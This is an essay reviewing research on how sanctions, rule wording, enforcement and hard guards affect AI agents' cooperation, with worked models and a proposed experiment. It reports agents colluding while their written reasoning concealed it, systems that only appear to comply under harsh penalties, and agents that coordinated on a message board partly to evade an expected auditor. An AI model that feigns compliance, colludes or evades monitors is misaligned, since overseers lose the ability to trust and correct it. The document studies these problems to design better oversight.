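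The researchers in this study could also move the small model's profits from 0.01 to 0.78 on the scale by adjusting its internal activity. Yet when a language model estimated the probability of collusion from the firms' written reasoning, its average estimate stayed between 32% and 35%. If written reasoning can reveal so little about conduct, Penny's remarks about fines are poor evidence of why it broke the rule.

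### A town with one troublemaker

In the market studies, every firm in a run had the same instructions. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, by contrast, placed ten agents with different characters in a simulated town and studied how they responded to punishment for crime. The agents could work, talk and vote, but they could also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. One agent, Anchor, had instructions in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations.

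One version of the town had no enforcement. In the other two, victims and witnesses could report crimes, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction. Proof was uncertain in one of these, with success rates taken from Australian crime statistics, and certain in the other, because the town kept a signed record of every action.

| Crimes over five runs | No enforcement | Sanctions, uncertain proof | Sanctions, certain proof |
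|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 152 | 249 | 251 |
| The other nine agents together | 39 | 18 | 9 |

Total crime was higher with sanctions, but the breakdown suggests that sanctions worked on the nine ordinary agents and failed on the one instructed to cause trouble. This could be crowding in, since sanctions achieved more with the better-disposed agents. The nine may also have responded simply because they had less to gain from crime, in which case the sanctions would not have needed to change their dispositions. The number of crimes also varied widely between runs, ranging from 2 to 123 with certain proof, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not attempt significance tests.

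Sanctions were also rare in this study. Agents had to visit a police station to report a crime, and they reported only 16% of crimes when proof was uncertain and 4% when it was certain. In a later study, where agents could file reports from anywhere, the agent instructed to create conflict received 54 of the 57 sanctions but kept committing crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time, or one turn.

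Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions do not change the behaviour of the agents that receive them, unlike in human societies. This conclusion is too general, because the sanctioned agent was nearly always the same one, Anchor. In the first of these studies, Anchor's profile told it to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict in its reasoning. A sanction can deter an agent only by reducing something the agent pursues, and this one may have increased it. Anchor's persistence is also not evidence of crowding out, because its instructions gave it no disposition to behave well.

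A third study replaced the honest authority with one of the three organisations that the agents belonged to. This organisation hosted the town and decided which reports to uphold. When it cheated, it upheld none of the 42 complaints against its own agents and all 55 of the false reports it made against innocent agents. The agents in the town kept filing reports, did not retaliate, and never proposed expelling any of the cheating organisation's agents, although the rules allowed it. This is some evidence that agents do not respond to bad news about a sanctioner as people do, but they may have failed to notice the pattern.

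All the agents in these studies ran on Grok, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues chose because it had been the most violent model in an earlier, similar simulation. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol that kept the signed record, and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. They reduced the risk of bias by registering their hypotheses in advance and publishing every run. Their main practical finding is that crime disappears when the system refuses criminal actions before they take effect. Because such a refusal is a hard limit rather than a sanction, this finding is not evidence of how agents respond to punishment.

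### Public goods games with language models

Much of the human evidence comes from the public goods game, so testing models on it allows a more direct comparison with people. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let language models choose between a group with sanctions and one without. According to a summary by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, often avoided the group with sanctions and contributed little. Some other models joined it and cooperated.

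Because the models chose their own groups, the experiment does not show that sanctions alone caused the cooperation in the group that had them. Models that were already more cooperative may have been more willing to join that group, just as Indian villages that agree on rules may already be better at maintaining their canals. To measure crowding, researchers would need to assign the same model to both groups and compare its contributions with what self-interest predicts in each.

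Other experiments that Hyland-Wood and colleagues review also show that the response to punishment depends on the model and the task. In *Law in Silico*, simulated people committed fewer crimes when they believed the punishment was more severe. In a game where agents made donations over many generations, costly punishment helped one model's population keep cooperating. In a market of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than costly sanctions. These results concern only the total effect of a sanction, so they cannot show whether there was any crowding.

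In a public goods experiment from June 2026, the option to punish raised people's contributions but not those of the language models tested. This result alone does not show that sanctions crowd out cooperation in language models. A model may not respond to punishment because it already contributes nearly everything or because it is indifferent to its own payoff. Crowding out could also leave contributions unchanged, if a loss of goodwill cancelled the direct effect of the punishment.

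## Does crowding out mean that sanctions should be lighter?

A small fine made some of the purchasing agents in the toner experiment less likely to follow a regulation. This does not necessarily mean that a platform whose agents react this way should fine them less, or not at all. Bowles and Hwang showed that a sanctioner who knows about crowding out may be right to use more of an incentive than one who doesn't, or less of it, or none. Titmuss, writing about paying for blood, had concluded that an incentive that works less well than it appears to should be used less. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare the problem to that of a doctor who learns that a treatment is weaker than he thought, and who might either stop prescribing it or raise the dose.

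### The best size for a sanction

The argument for heavier sanctions is clearest when the sanctioner has a fixed target. Bowles and Hwang imagine a planner who wants a certain share of the population to complete a set number of hours of first-aid training, and who pays people by the hour to do it. If crowding out halves the effect of each dollar, the planner has to pay twice as much to reach the target. Crowding out therefore calls for a larger payment unless it is so strong that paying people reduces the hours they train, in which case the planner should pay nothing.

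Most sanctioners can tolerate some shortfall, so they have to weigh it against the cost of the sanction. Suppose that an AI agent shows 6 units of restraint without a sanction, and that the target is 10. If the agent's restraint is a and the sanction is s, the sanctioner's loss is

½(10 − a)² + ½s²

The first term is the harm from the shortfall, which grows faster than the shortfall. The second is the cost of monitoring, disputes and mistaken fines, which grows faster than the sanction. With no sanction the shortfall is 4, so the loss is 8. The table shows the best positive sanction under four assumptions about crowding out.

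| Effect of the sanction on the disposition | Restraint | Best positive sanction | Restraint at that sanction | Loss (8 with no sanction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (separability) | 6 + s | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Its presence removes 1 unit | 5 + s | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| Its presence removes 2 units | 4 + s | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| It loses half the effect of each unit | 6 + s/2 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 6.4 |

In the second row, having any sanction at all reduces restraint by one unit, but each unit of sanction still adds as much restraint as before. Because the shortfall is larger, reducing it is worth more, and the best sanction rises to 2.5. In the third row, it rises to 3 for the same reason, but the loss is then 9, and the sanctioner would do better with no sanction.

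As the amount removed by the sanction's presence increases to about 1.7 units, the best sanction rises gradually from 2 to about 2.8. Beyond that point, the best sanction is zero. Hwang and Bowles (2014), in *Optimal Incentives with State-Dependent Preferences*, find the same pattern in a more general model. In their illustration, the best incentive grows until its presence removes about 57% of people's baseline social preferences, then drops to zero.

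The last row is an example of marginal crowding out, which has two opposing effects. It increases the shortfall, which is a reason to use more of the sanction, but it also makes each unit less effective, which is a reason to use less. Here the second effect is stronger, so Titmuss's advice is right. If sanctions cost a quarter as much, his advice would be wrong, because the best sanction would be 3.2 under separability and 4 with crowding out. Categorical crowding out increases the shortfall without making each unit less effective, which is why Hwang and Bowles find that it justifies a larger incentive in a wider range of cases.

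A sanctioner who doesn't know about crowding out would choose 2 in every row. In the second and fourth rows, this mistake adds very little to the loss, which is 6.5 in both. In the third row, the loss is 10, compared with 8 for no sanction. In this example, the exact size of the sanction matters much less than whether there is one.

In Bowles and Hwang's simulation, crowding out can justify a larger subsidy even when it destroys most of the subsidy's effect. The simulation has 10,000 people who can each contribute between 0 and 1 to a public good with diminishing returns. When crowding out destroys 90% of the subsidy's effect, the best subsidy rises from 0.67 to 0.77, even though the average contribution falls from 0.215 to 0.024, about a ninth as much. The best subsidy starts to fall only when crowding out destroys more than 91% of the effect.

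All these arguments for a larger sanction assume that the first units of restraint are worth more than the last. That holds for a service that can handle slight overuse but crashes under heavy overuse, and not for the database in the first section. Its throttle delivers 10 units in total when the agents request 40, about 13 when they request 30, and 20 when they request 20, so the last ten units of restraint are worth twice as much as the first ten. If crowding out keeps the agents far from the target, a slightly larger sanction gains little, and a lighter one may be best. A platform needs to know how its service behaves under load as well as how its agents respond to fines.

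Bowles and Hwang count it as a loss if an incentive makes contributing less satisfying. Hwang and Bowles leave this out, just as they would not count an addict's lost high against treatment, though they accept that a strict utilitarian might count both. The loss in the table also leaves it out, so it doesn't require deciding whether an AI agent gets any satisfaction from restraint. Either way, crowding out can justify a larger incentive.

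### Dividing effort between training and enforcement

The table treats the agent's disposition as fixed, but a developer can strengthen it, and the effect of doing so depends on the sanction. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that when incentives and social preferences are substitutes, a society can settle into either of two stable arrangements. In one, the government relies heavily on incentives and few people are civic-minded, because there is little point in teaching a motive that the incentives will suppress. In the other, most people are civic-minded and the government uses few incentives, because incentives would do little good.

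The same thing can happen between a developer and a platform. Suppose an agent would show 2 units of restraint with no disposition, and any sanction halves the force of its disposition. The developer and the platform both want to reduce the shortfall from 10 units, but each counts only its own costs. Training a disposition of strength λ0 costs the developer ½λ0², and a sanction of size s costs the platform ½s².

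| | Disposition | Sanction | Restraint | Harm and costs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on training | 4 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Reliance on enforcement | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

In the first arrangement, the developer trains a disposition of 4 because each unit adds a full unit of restraint. This is the third row of the earlier table, where a sanction would remove 2 units, so the platform imposes none. In the second, the sanction halves the restraint that each unit of disposition adds, so the developer trains a disposition of only 1.8. The platform then has good reason to keep its sanction, because there is little disposition to crowd out.

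Neither the developer nor the platform can do better by changing course alone, even though one arrangement is better overall, which with these numbers is the one with enforcement. If sanctions cost the platform twice as much, both arrangements would still be stable, but the one without sanctions would be better. So if a platform tries a fine on well-disposed agents and finds that it does harm, it has learned only that the fine is wrong for those agents. To compare the two arrangements, the developer and the platform would have to change the training and the sanction together.

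Bowles and Polanía-Reyes offer the two arrangements as an implication of their theory and give no examples of societies that have settled into either. The argument also depends on crowding out. If a sanction strengthened the disposition, more enforcement would give the developer a reason to do more training.

Training and enforcement can also compete simply because effective enforcement leaves less for training to improve. In Hwang and Bowles's 2017 model of learned values, the better a subsidy works, the fewer self-interested people remain for schools to convert. Similarly, once a fine has brought an agent close to the target, better training can bring it only a little closer, even if the fine has not harmed the agent's disposition.

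But an agent works in many places, and not all of them have fines. Hwang and Bowles note that a planner may want civic-minded citizens because many public goods depend on conduct that nobody can observe well enough to subsidise. The calculation for the developer and the platform leaves out this benefit because it covers restraint in only one place. A disposition trained once may be useful wherever the agent works, whereas each platform has to pay for its own enforcement. This favours more training than a calculation for any single platform would support.

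Hwang and Bowles show that a larger incentive is less often the best response to crowding out if the planner has another way to encourage contributions that incentives don't undermine, such as publicity about people's duty to contribute. Training an AI agent would therefore weaken the case for raising a sanction only if it produced a disposition that held up under a fine.

Trained dispositions need maintenance, because later training that rewards only the task can undo them. In the model of Brennan and colleagues, the amount of such training needed to reverse a disposition is roughly proportional to the experience behind it. But violations can begin well before the reversal, and an agent that forgets old experience is more vulnerable. A developer that keeps retraining its agents on new tasks may therefore have to keep retraining their dispositions too, or rely more on enforcement. For conduct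 where a single violation would be disastrous, Brennan and colleagues consider a built-in prohibition that no later experience can undo, although later experience then couldn't correct a mistaken prohibition either.

### Agents with nothing to crowd out

For an agent with no cooperative disposition, restraint is 2 + s, the best sanction is 4, and a sanctioner who knows about crowding out would choose the same sanction as one who doesn't. The platform in the example should therefore fine this agent heavily and an agent with a disposition of 4 not at all. Bowles and Hwang observe that a planner could in theory tailor incentives to each citizen, but would seldom have the necessary information and might violate liberal principles by using it. A platform that knows which model each agent runs on could test the models separately, and the objection based on liberal principles seems weaker for software.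 However, operators would then have an incentive to make their agents' dispositions look more cooperative than they are.

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an extreme version of the indifferent agent, an AI far more capable than any human that gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, the humans decide whether to spend resources to recover the zinc and punish the theft.

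Suppose that the AI gains 3 from trade and 5 from an unpunished theft, but loses 2 if the humans punish it. The humans lose 4 from an unpunished theft. If they would lose only 3 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they will do it. The AI can predict this, so it trades. If they would lose 6, they will leave the theft unpunished, so the AI steals.

To deter theft, the AI has to believe the threat, and the punishment has to be severe enough to make theft worse than trade. Extra severity beyond that point adds nothing and can do harm. If a harsher punishment is worse for the humans to carry out, they may no longer be willing to use it. So the absence of crowding out removes one objection to heavy sanctions but doesn't make the heaviest one best. Thompson's basic model assumes that the humans notice every theft. If they miss some, a more severe punishment could make up for the lower chance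 of getting caught.

Thompson also argues that even an AI too strong to punish might hold back. Humans might be able to move to a rival AI's territory, a patient AI might want to keep them productive, and humans could refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless the AI paid in advance. These reasons all depend on the AI's own payoff, so its restraint would disappear wherever none of them applied. In the running example, if the sanction failed, the indifferent agent's restraint would fall to 2 units, while an agent with a disposition of 4 would still show 6 units, as long as the sanction had not done lasting damage.

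### Penalties that are too severe

Heavy penalties can also undermine the checking they depend on. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models two AI systems in training: a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to check the answers. The solver gains from getting a bad answer accepted. The auditor gains from catching one but loses a little with each check and each false alarm.

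Suppose that the auditor gains 10 from a catch, loses 1 on every check and loses another 2 on a false alarm. Checking then breaks even when a quarter of the answers are bad, since an average check gains 2.5 and loses 1 plus 1.5 from false alarms. The auditor would check more and deter the solver if more answers were bad, and would check less if fewer were. Now suppose that the solver gains 2 from a bad answer and is 4 worse off if the auditor catches it. The solver breaks even when the auditor checks half the answers, or a quarter of them if the penalty doubles to 8. The harsher penalty therefore reduces checking but leaves a quarter of the answers bad, because that share depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

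A platform could avoid this by committing to inspect a fixed share of conduct however rare violations become. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the two systems may never settle at the balance point. Their solution is an algorithm that keeps adjusting both systems' rewards as they learn. In tests with a small language model, it cut hallucinations on programming problems by as much as 52%. This supports paying attention to the auditor's incentives, but the tests did not isolate the effect of harsher penalties.

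Severe penalties may also favour agents that only appear to comply. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study this with a model of natural selection, in which the AI systems that people copy most become the most common. Humans penalise systems they judge to be self-serving by restricting how much anyone can copy them. If the penalty is too light, self-serving systems still spread fastest, because real compliance slows a system's spread. But evaluators sometimes penalise a compliant system by mistake. As the penalty grows, these mistakes do more harm to compliant systems, while systems that only appear to comply escape it. Above a certain level of severity, systems that only appear to comply spread faster than those that really do.

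Real compliance is therefore the agent's best option only when the penalty lies between two limits. More evaluation mistakes narrow this range, and no penalty works if there are enough mistakes or if looking compliant is easier than complying. More accurate evaluation widens the range, so a platform that can improve its inspections may be able to use heavier penalties safely.

The penalty changes which systems are common without weakening any system's disposition, so this is not crowding out. Under crowding out, a platform would measure less restraint than predicted, but here measured restraint could look excellent while real restraint declined. Lo and Zhao describe their limits as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, and their model leaves out strategic reasoning by the AI systems. They also find that compliance established by penalties erodes after the penalties end unless something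 else continues to reward it. A platform that used a period of strict enforcement to remove bad agents could not then count on the good ones to remain common.

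## What kind of sanction would reinforce an AI agent's dispositions?

After setting the size of the penalty for overuse, a platform still has to decide what to call it, who will set and enforce it, and what happens to the agent afterwards. In people, these choices often determine whether a penalty weakens or strengthens goodwill. The human evidence favours penalties that come with a reason, treat the conduct as a violation rather than a service with a fee, and have the agreement of the people subject to them. It also favours ensuring that nobody profits from enforcement and assuring each person that the rule binds the others. There is also a case for letting offenders regain good standing. Some of these features are much more likely than others to work on AI agents.

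### Reasons and wording

The French town that succeeded in fining parents for lateness also told them how it caused trouble for the staff. More generally, Bowles recommends that policies combine incentives with moral messages, but Kranton objects that he gives policymakers little guidance on how to do this.

Giving an AI agent the reason for a rule could suggest that the rule is serious and help the agent apply it in circumstances that the wording doesn't cover. Suppose five agents share a database and are told, "Request no more than 4 units." In an hour when only two of them have work, they can't tell from this rule alone whether they could safely take more. If they also know that "the database slows down for everyone when total requests exceed 20 units," each of the two can work out that it can safely take 8.

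The nearest evidence comes from the notes about outside opinion in the toner experiments of Okamoto and colleagues. When the regulation was announced without a fine, criticism from community groups raised compliance. News that competitors were adopting the same standard also raised the average, from about 70% to 80%, and press coverage raised it to 92%. Under the small fine, Grok complied 68% of the time with the community note and 8% without it. But these notes also gave the company a commercial motive, and none of them explained what the regulation was for. A good reason is therefore likely to raise compliance, but it is much less certain that it changes how an agent reacts to a penalty.

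The case for wording the rule as a prohibition is stronger, because an agent only has to respond to cues to shift from seeing the rule as a duty to seeing the penalty as a price. In the toner experiments, changing the name of the penalty had inconsistent effects, but changing the verb in the rule had very large ones. Each figure in the table shows Grok's compliance over about 25 trials.

| Verb in the rule | No fine | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
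|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Expects" | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| "Recommends" | 8% | 24% | 88% | 100% |
| "Encourages" | 0% | 4% | 64% | 92% |

Grok's compliance depended on the financial incentives when the rule used weaker verbs, but with "expects" it was already so high that the fine could add little. DeepSeek showed a milder version of the same pattern, while GPT-OSS complied fully with all seven verbs. A clear duty does not keep every model compliant when a small fine is attached, since Gemini's compliance collapsed under one even when the regulation "required" certified suppliers.

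A charge can also work without being described as a penalty for breaking a rule. Ireland put a small tax on plastic bags in 2002, and Kranton reports that their use fell by 94% within two weeks. Self-interest may explain much of the drop, since shoppers could avoid the tax by bringing a bag from home.

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, asked seven models to choose how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a common pool, with a number already filled in. The models tended to move towards that number, but less so when the prompt added "select whatever number you prefer". A platform could therefore fill in 4 units on its request form and leave out any wording that invites agents to choose freely. If agents then requested about 4 units, that would not show that they respected a fair share, because the models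 in the study also moved towards a number that served neither the group nor the player.

Okamoto and colleagues instead suggest leaving the size of the fine out of the prompt for models such as Gemini. This may work as long as the agent assumes the penalty is severe. It would stop working once the agent learned the amount, and a platform can hardly hide its fines from the operators who pay them.

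### Who makes the rule and who enforces it

Students complied more with a fine when their own group had voted for it. A vote could have a similar effect on an AI agent, by showing it what the others intend to do or by leaving a record of its commitment in its notes. The effect of the record would be fragile, because an operator can delete the notes or replace the agent with one that made no such commitment.

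Some evidence suggests that agents can govern themselves. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which groups of GPT-4 agents sharing a resource survived longer and did better with an elected leader than without one. But agents may not agree to effective penalties. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that agents wrote by deliberation with rules that an outside optimisation program evolved. One group of agents in a public goods game required members to contribute at least 1% of their wealth, with automatic deductions that nothing in the simulation carried out. An evolved rule required players to punish anyone who had contributed less than 10 tokens. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents sharing a fishery wrote their laws as short programs. They drafted laws that would have saved the group, including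 some that removed members, and then voted them down.

A platform could respond by drafting rules that include a workable sanction and letting the agents choose among them. We don't know whether the choice itself would make agents more compliant, but researchers could test this by repeating Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment with AI agents.

People cooperate less when the punisher profits. The evidence on whether AI agents do the same is weak, but it suggests they don't. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, agents kept turning to the organisation that was cheating them, filing 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second.

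There are other good reasons to avoid a profiting enforcer. It has a motive to fine the innocent, and the human operators may well resent it. Leaving enforcement to the agents is also risky. In Anagnou and Salge's donation game, Claude agents punished sparingly and did slightly better for it, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources. In another study, with agents told to be very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated in two of ten runs, and agents punished those who had punished the cheats.

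### Assurance that the rule binds everyone

Many people will do their share if they expect others to do theirs. Giving an AI agent the same assurance could backfire, because overuse can be more profitable when others hold back. In the running example, where each unit is worth $10 to an operator, an agent that asks for 8 units instead of 4 gains about $7.70 an hour if the other four agents also ask for 8, but about $15.60 if they all hold back.

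*Exploit or conform?* (Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2026) reports an experiment in which three open-weight models responded opportunistically to information about others. The models played a Snowdrift game, in which one player's work benefits both. A player gains $3 if only the partner works, $2.25 if they share the work, $1.50 from working alone, and nothing if neither works. A player therefore earns more by doing the opposite of what the partner does. The prompt also gave the percentage of people in the wider community who believed that cooperating was good. As this percentage rose, the models generally cooperated less, as if they took it to mean that they could safely leave the work to someone else.

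When the prompt added that the user cared about conforming to the community and being consistent, as well as about money, the relationship reversed, and the models generally cooperated more as the community's support for cooperation rose. This is partly obedience, since the prompt told the models what to care about. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always pays more, even with that prompt the models cooperated consistently only when they did not also have to state a belief about what others should do. Klingborg and colleagues suspect this was partly because stating a belief let the models conform in words alone.

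These results concern what a community approves of, not assurances that others will comply. They still make it fairly likely that information about other agents matters, and they show that the direction of its effect depends on context. A platform should present such an assurance as part of a shared obligation ("all five agents must keep to 4 units"), not just as a forecast of low demand.

### A route back to good standing

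Human experiments on sanctions offer little direct evidence about restoring offenders' standing. The argument for restoring it is mostly about incentives. A permanently banned agent has nothing more to lose, and it may do better to hide its conduct or return under a new name than to reform.

In a simulated market built by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a fined firm earned a credit after two consecutive rounds without signs of market division, and could use it to lower its next fine by one level. Over 90 runs, firms earned 30 credits and used 24. The study tested warnings, fines, suspensions and credits as a package, so the effect of the credits alone is unknown.

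Evidence from the toner experiments supports warning an agent before any penalty. When a purchasing agent had recommended an uncertified supplier, asking whether it could double-check often led it to change its answer. When it had recommended a certified one, it usually stood by its choice. The question worked less well after pressure from an employee. Kimi corrected 62% of its spontaneous violations, but only 20% of those that followed a remark about a tight budget. Warnings still seem worth including, since they can correct an agent with little effort. There is no comparable evidence that a route back protects the agent's disposition.

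### Two regimes with the same penalty

Suppose the platform is choosing between two systems for its database. In the first, an operator pays a usage charge of $5 for every hour in which its agent requests more than 4 units. In the second, the agents have voted, with their operators' consent, for a limit of 4 units each, because the database can serve only 20. An agent that breaks the limit has a one-in-eight chance of being caught. If caught, it loses an hour's fair share of access, worth $40 if the others comply, and then returns in good standing. The expected penalty is $5, the same as the usage charge.

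The platform also earns money from the charge but not from a suspension. If all five agents overuse the database, the charge brings in $25 an hour, so the platform profits from the congestion it is supposed to prevent.

To see what different views predict, assume that each agent requests either 4 units or 8. The gain from requesting 8 is $15.60 for the first agent, $13.00 for the second, $10.80 for the third, $9.10 for the fourth and $7.70 for the fifth. A fair-minded agent will give up as much as $9 an hour to take only its share. With no sanction, four such agents overuse the database, and the fifth would gain too little to join them. If the $5 penalty adds to the $9, an agent overuses the database only when it gains more than $14, so only one does.

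| Number of agents that overuse the database | No rule | Usage charge | Agreed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that care only about money | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Loyal agents that obey prohibitions | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fair-minded, under separability | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair-minded, if a charge removes their sense of duty | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| The same, if the agreed limit also strengthens it to $12 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The toner experiments make it likely that the agreed limit would work better than the charge. A usage charge implies that overuse is permitted, and under the small fine the purchasing agents complied far less often when the regulation was optional than when it was required. The benefit of adding the penalty to the limit is less clear, since the agents nearly always obeyed the required version when no fine appeared in the note. A platform should therefore also try the agreed limit without a penalty.

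In the separability row, the $5 penalty changes nothing for agents that care only about money, but it stops three of the four fair-minded overusers without changing their values. The penalty is too small to deter overuse alone but large enough to do so when combined with a fair-minded disposition. A researcher who only counted overusers might mistake this for crowding in.

### Dispositions that ignore incentives

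A developer could try to make an agent's disposition independent of sanctions, instead of designing sanctions to suit the disposition. It would train the agent in simulations with no penalties, small penalties and large penalties, described in many ways, and reward the same restraint in all of them. If this worked, separability would hold by design. Platforms could set penalties without knowing how each agent had been trained, and a test of the disposition in one setting would remain valid in another. Most importantly, the agent would restrain itself where no rule existed yet.

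Some models already come close to ignoring fines in narrow circumstances. When the regulation was a requirement, five of the twelve models in the toner experiments complied in every trial, with or without the small fine. But when the regulation was only announced, adding the fine reduced compliance by one of the five, Grok, from 60% to 8%. With that same wording and fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time when an employee needed the toner quickly, unless its standing instructions told it to obey the law. Training an agent to ignore fines would not stop it from yielding to other pressures.

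Under this strategy, a sanction cannot strengthen the disposition. The strategy also discards information, because an agent can learn from a new or unusually heavy penalty that some conduct does more harm than it had realised. A disposition that ignored such signals would have to be right from the start.

Baum and colleagues doubt that training can certify a disposition, but their deeper objection is that relying on one makes the agent the final authority over its own conduct exactly where oversight is missing. People accept this from each other partly because a person has a claim to run their own life, and Baum and colleagues see no such claim, by default, for a deployed machine. This is a strong argument against relying on a disposition alone to prevent a disaster. It is a weaker argument against using one as a supplement, because an uncertified disposition may still do some good.

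### Making harmful actions unavailable

Baum and colleagues would rather remove the harmful option. A fixed program outside the model would check each action against explicit rules and block any that broke them. This protection would not depend on the agent's preferences or on whether it expected to be monitored, and engineers could verify the program once instead of testing every new version of the model. They warn against using another language model as the guard, since a capable agent could learn which violations it misses.

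Hyland-Wood and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. Across 18 runs with a strict guard, the system blocked 341 attempted crimes, and none succeeded. Prevention also spares the victims, whereas in two versions of the town that relied on reports and sanctions, offenders committed 28 and 33 crimes against agents who had reported them.

For the database, the equivalent is a cap of 4 units per agent. It would end the overuse at once, and if all five agents always had work, no sanction could do better. But if only two have work in some hour, the cap leaves 12 of the 20 units idle. The cap could adjust to demand, but agents could then exaggerate their demand. The platform would then need a rule requiring honest requests, which is much harder to program.

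Prevention also doesn't stop behavior its designers failed to list. In one run where the guard allowed a limited number of each kind of crime, agents used up their allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. Baum and colleagues cite a more serious case from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised, partly to evade the scorer they expected to audit them. Baum and colleagues argue from this case for firm constraints at the boundaries between agents, but it also shows how hard it is to identify all those boundaries in advance. They accept that some norms, such as those against manipulation and misleading framing, need case-by-case interpretation, and that something like a disposition may be unavoidable for such norms.

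### Relying on enforcement alone

A platform could also ignore dispositions and make violations unprofitable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition as

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that a violation leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from that sanction, and Δπ is the gain from the violation. Any agent that responds to its payoff will then comply, whether its developer was careful or careless. The platform doesn't have to trust anyone's training, and it can inspect and correct its own rules. In their market, enforcement succeeded where a written prohibition had failed.

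The sanction needed to deter a violation grows as detection gets worse. The largest gain from overusing the database is $15.60, so the sanction has to be $125 if the platform catches one violation in eight, and $1,560 if it catches one in a hundred. In the simulated town, an agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. But agents reported only about a third of crimes, so even if every report had been proven, the expected loss would have been about 69 points, less than the gain.

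Enforcement alone cannot prevent violations that nobody can detect or that no rule describes. Such violations are possible in much of the trade among people. Kranton, summarising Bowles, notes that buyers often cannot verify quality even after a purchase, so contracts stay incomplete and the parties must trust each other to some extent. A purchasing agent that is honest only when penalties make honesty profitable would exploit the gaps in its contracts.

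A platform should therefore prevent harms that it can define precisely in advance, and it can penalise those it can recognise only afterwards. Dispositions matter most for the remaining conduct, which no penalty reaches directly. How a penalty is designed can still affect that conduct, if a penalty that weakens a disposition in one setting also weakens it in others.

### A decisive experiment

Researchers could test all this with the database by training three versions of one model, with a strong disposition to take only a fair share, a weak one, and none. Training in the disposition is better than describing it in the prompt, because a sentence about fairness and a sentence about fines might interact simply as pieces of text. Each version would play against four programmed partners that always request 4 units, so expectations about the others could not affect the result. A later round with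 five real agents would reintroduce those expectations.

The experiment would test each version under both framings, a usage charge and an agreed limit, at expected penalties of $0, $1, $5 and $20, for a total of 24 combinations. The chance of detection should stay at one in eight, and only the size of the penalty should change. The prompts for both framings should include the same numbers, and the deductions should be the same. The $0 prompt should also include a statement that there is no penalty, so that agents don't imagine a severe one. If the agreed limit and the charge had different effects, further runs could remove the limit's features one at a time, including its reason, vote and assurance.

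Counting violations would not be enough, for the reason shown by the comparison of regimes. The researchers should instead vary what a unit is worth to the operator and find each agent's breaking point, the gain at which it starts to overuse the database. Under separability, a penalty raises every version's breaking point by the same amount. The figures in the next table are invented.

| Breaking point, in dollars an hour | No disposition | Strong disposition |
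|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 9 |
| Expected penalty of $5, if the effects are separable | 5 | 14 |
| Same penalty, if they are substitutes | 5 | 11 |
| Same penalty, under strong crowding out | 5 | 7 |
| Same penalty, if they are complements | 5 | 17 |

The version without a disposition shows how well the model understands the penalty. If its breaking point rose by only $3, then under separability the breaking points of the other versions should also rise by $3. Varying the size of the penalty would distinguish categorical crowding out, such as a loss of $3 under every penalty, from marginal crowding out.

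Two sources of error could easily be larger than these differences. Montero-Porras and colleagues found that the same model could follow a suggestion closely under one wording and ignore it under a trivial rephrasing. Each framing would therefore need many paraphrases, and the difference between framings would have to exceed the variation among paraphrases of the same framing. The size of the payoffs can also affect behavior. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), five commercial models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five cooperated more with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one, but at larger scales Claude and Gemini did the reverse. The researchers should repeat the experiment with several models and with every amount multiplied by the same factor.

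The final stage would remove the penalty. Yehia and colleagues point out that the earlier enforcement studies they reviewed did not examine whether agents' compliance recovers after enforcement stops partway through a simulation. Some agents should keep their notes from the earlier rounds and others should lose them. An agent without notes must return to its original breaking point, because nothing about it has changed. If only the agents with notes stay below their original breaking points, the notes are responsible, and deleting them would undo the harm. A third group should receive further training while the penalty is in force. If their breaking points stay low after the penalty ends, even without notes, the sanction has changed the disposition itself, which corresponds to endogenous preferences in people.
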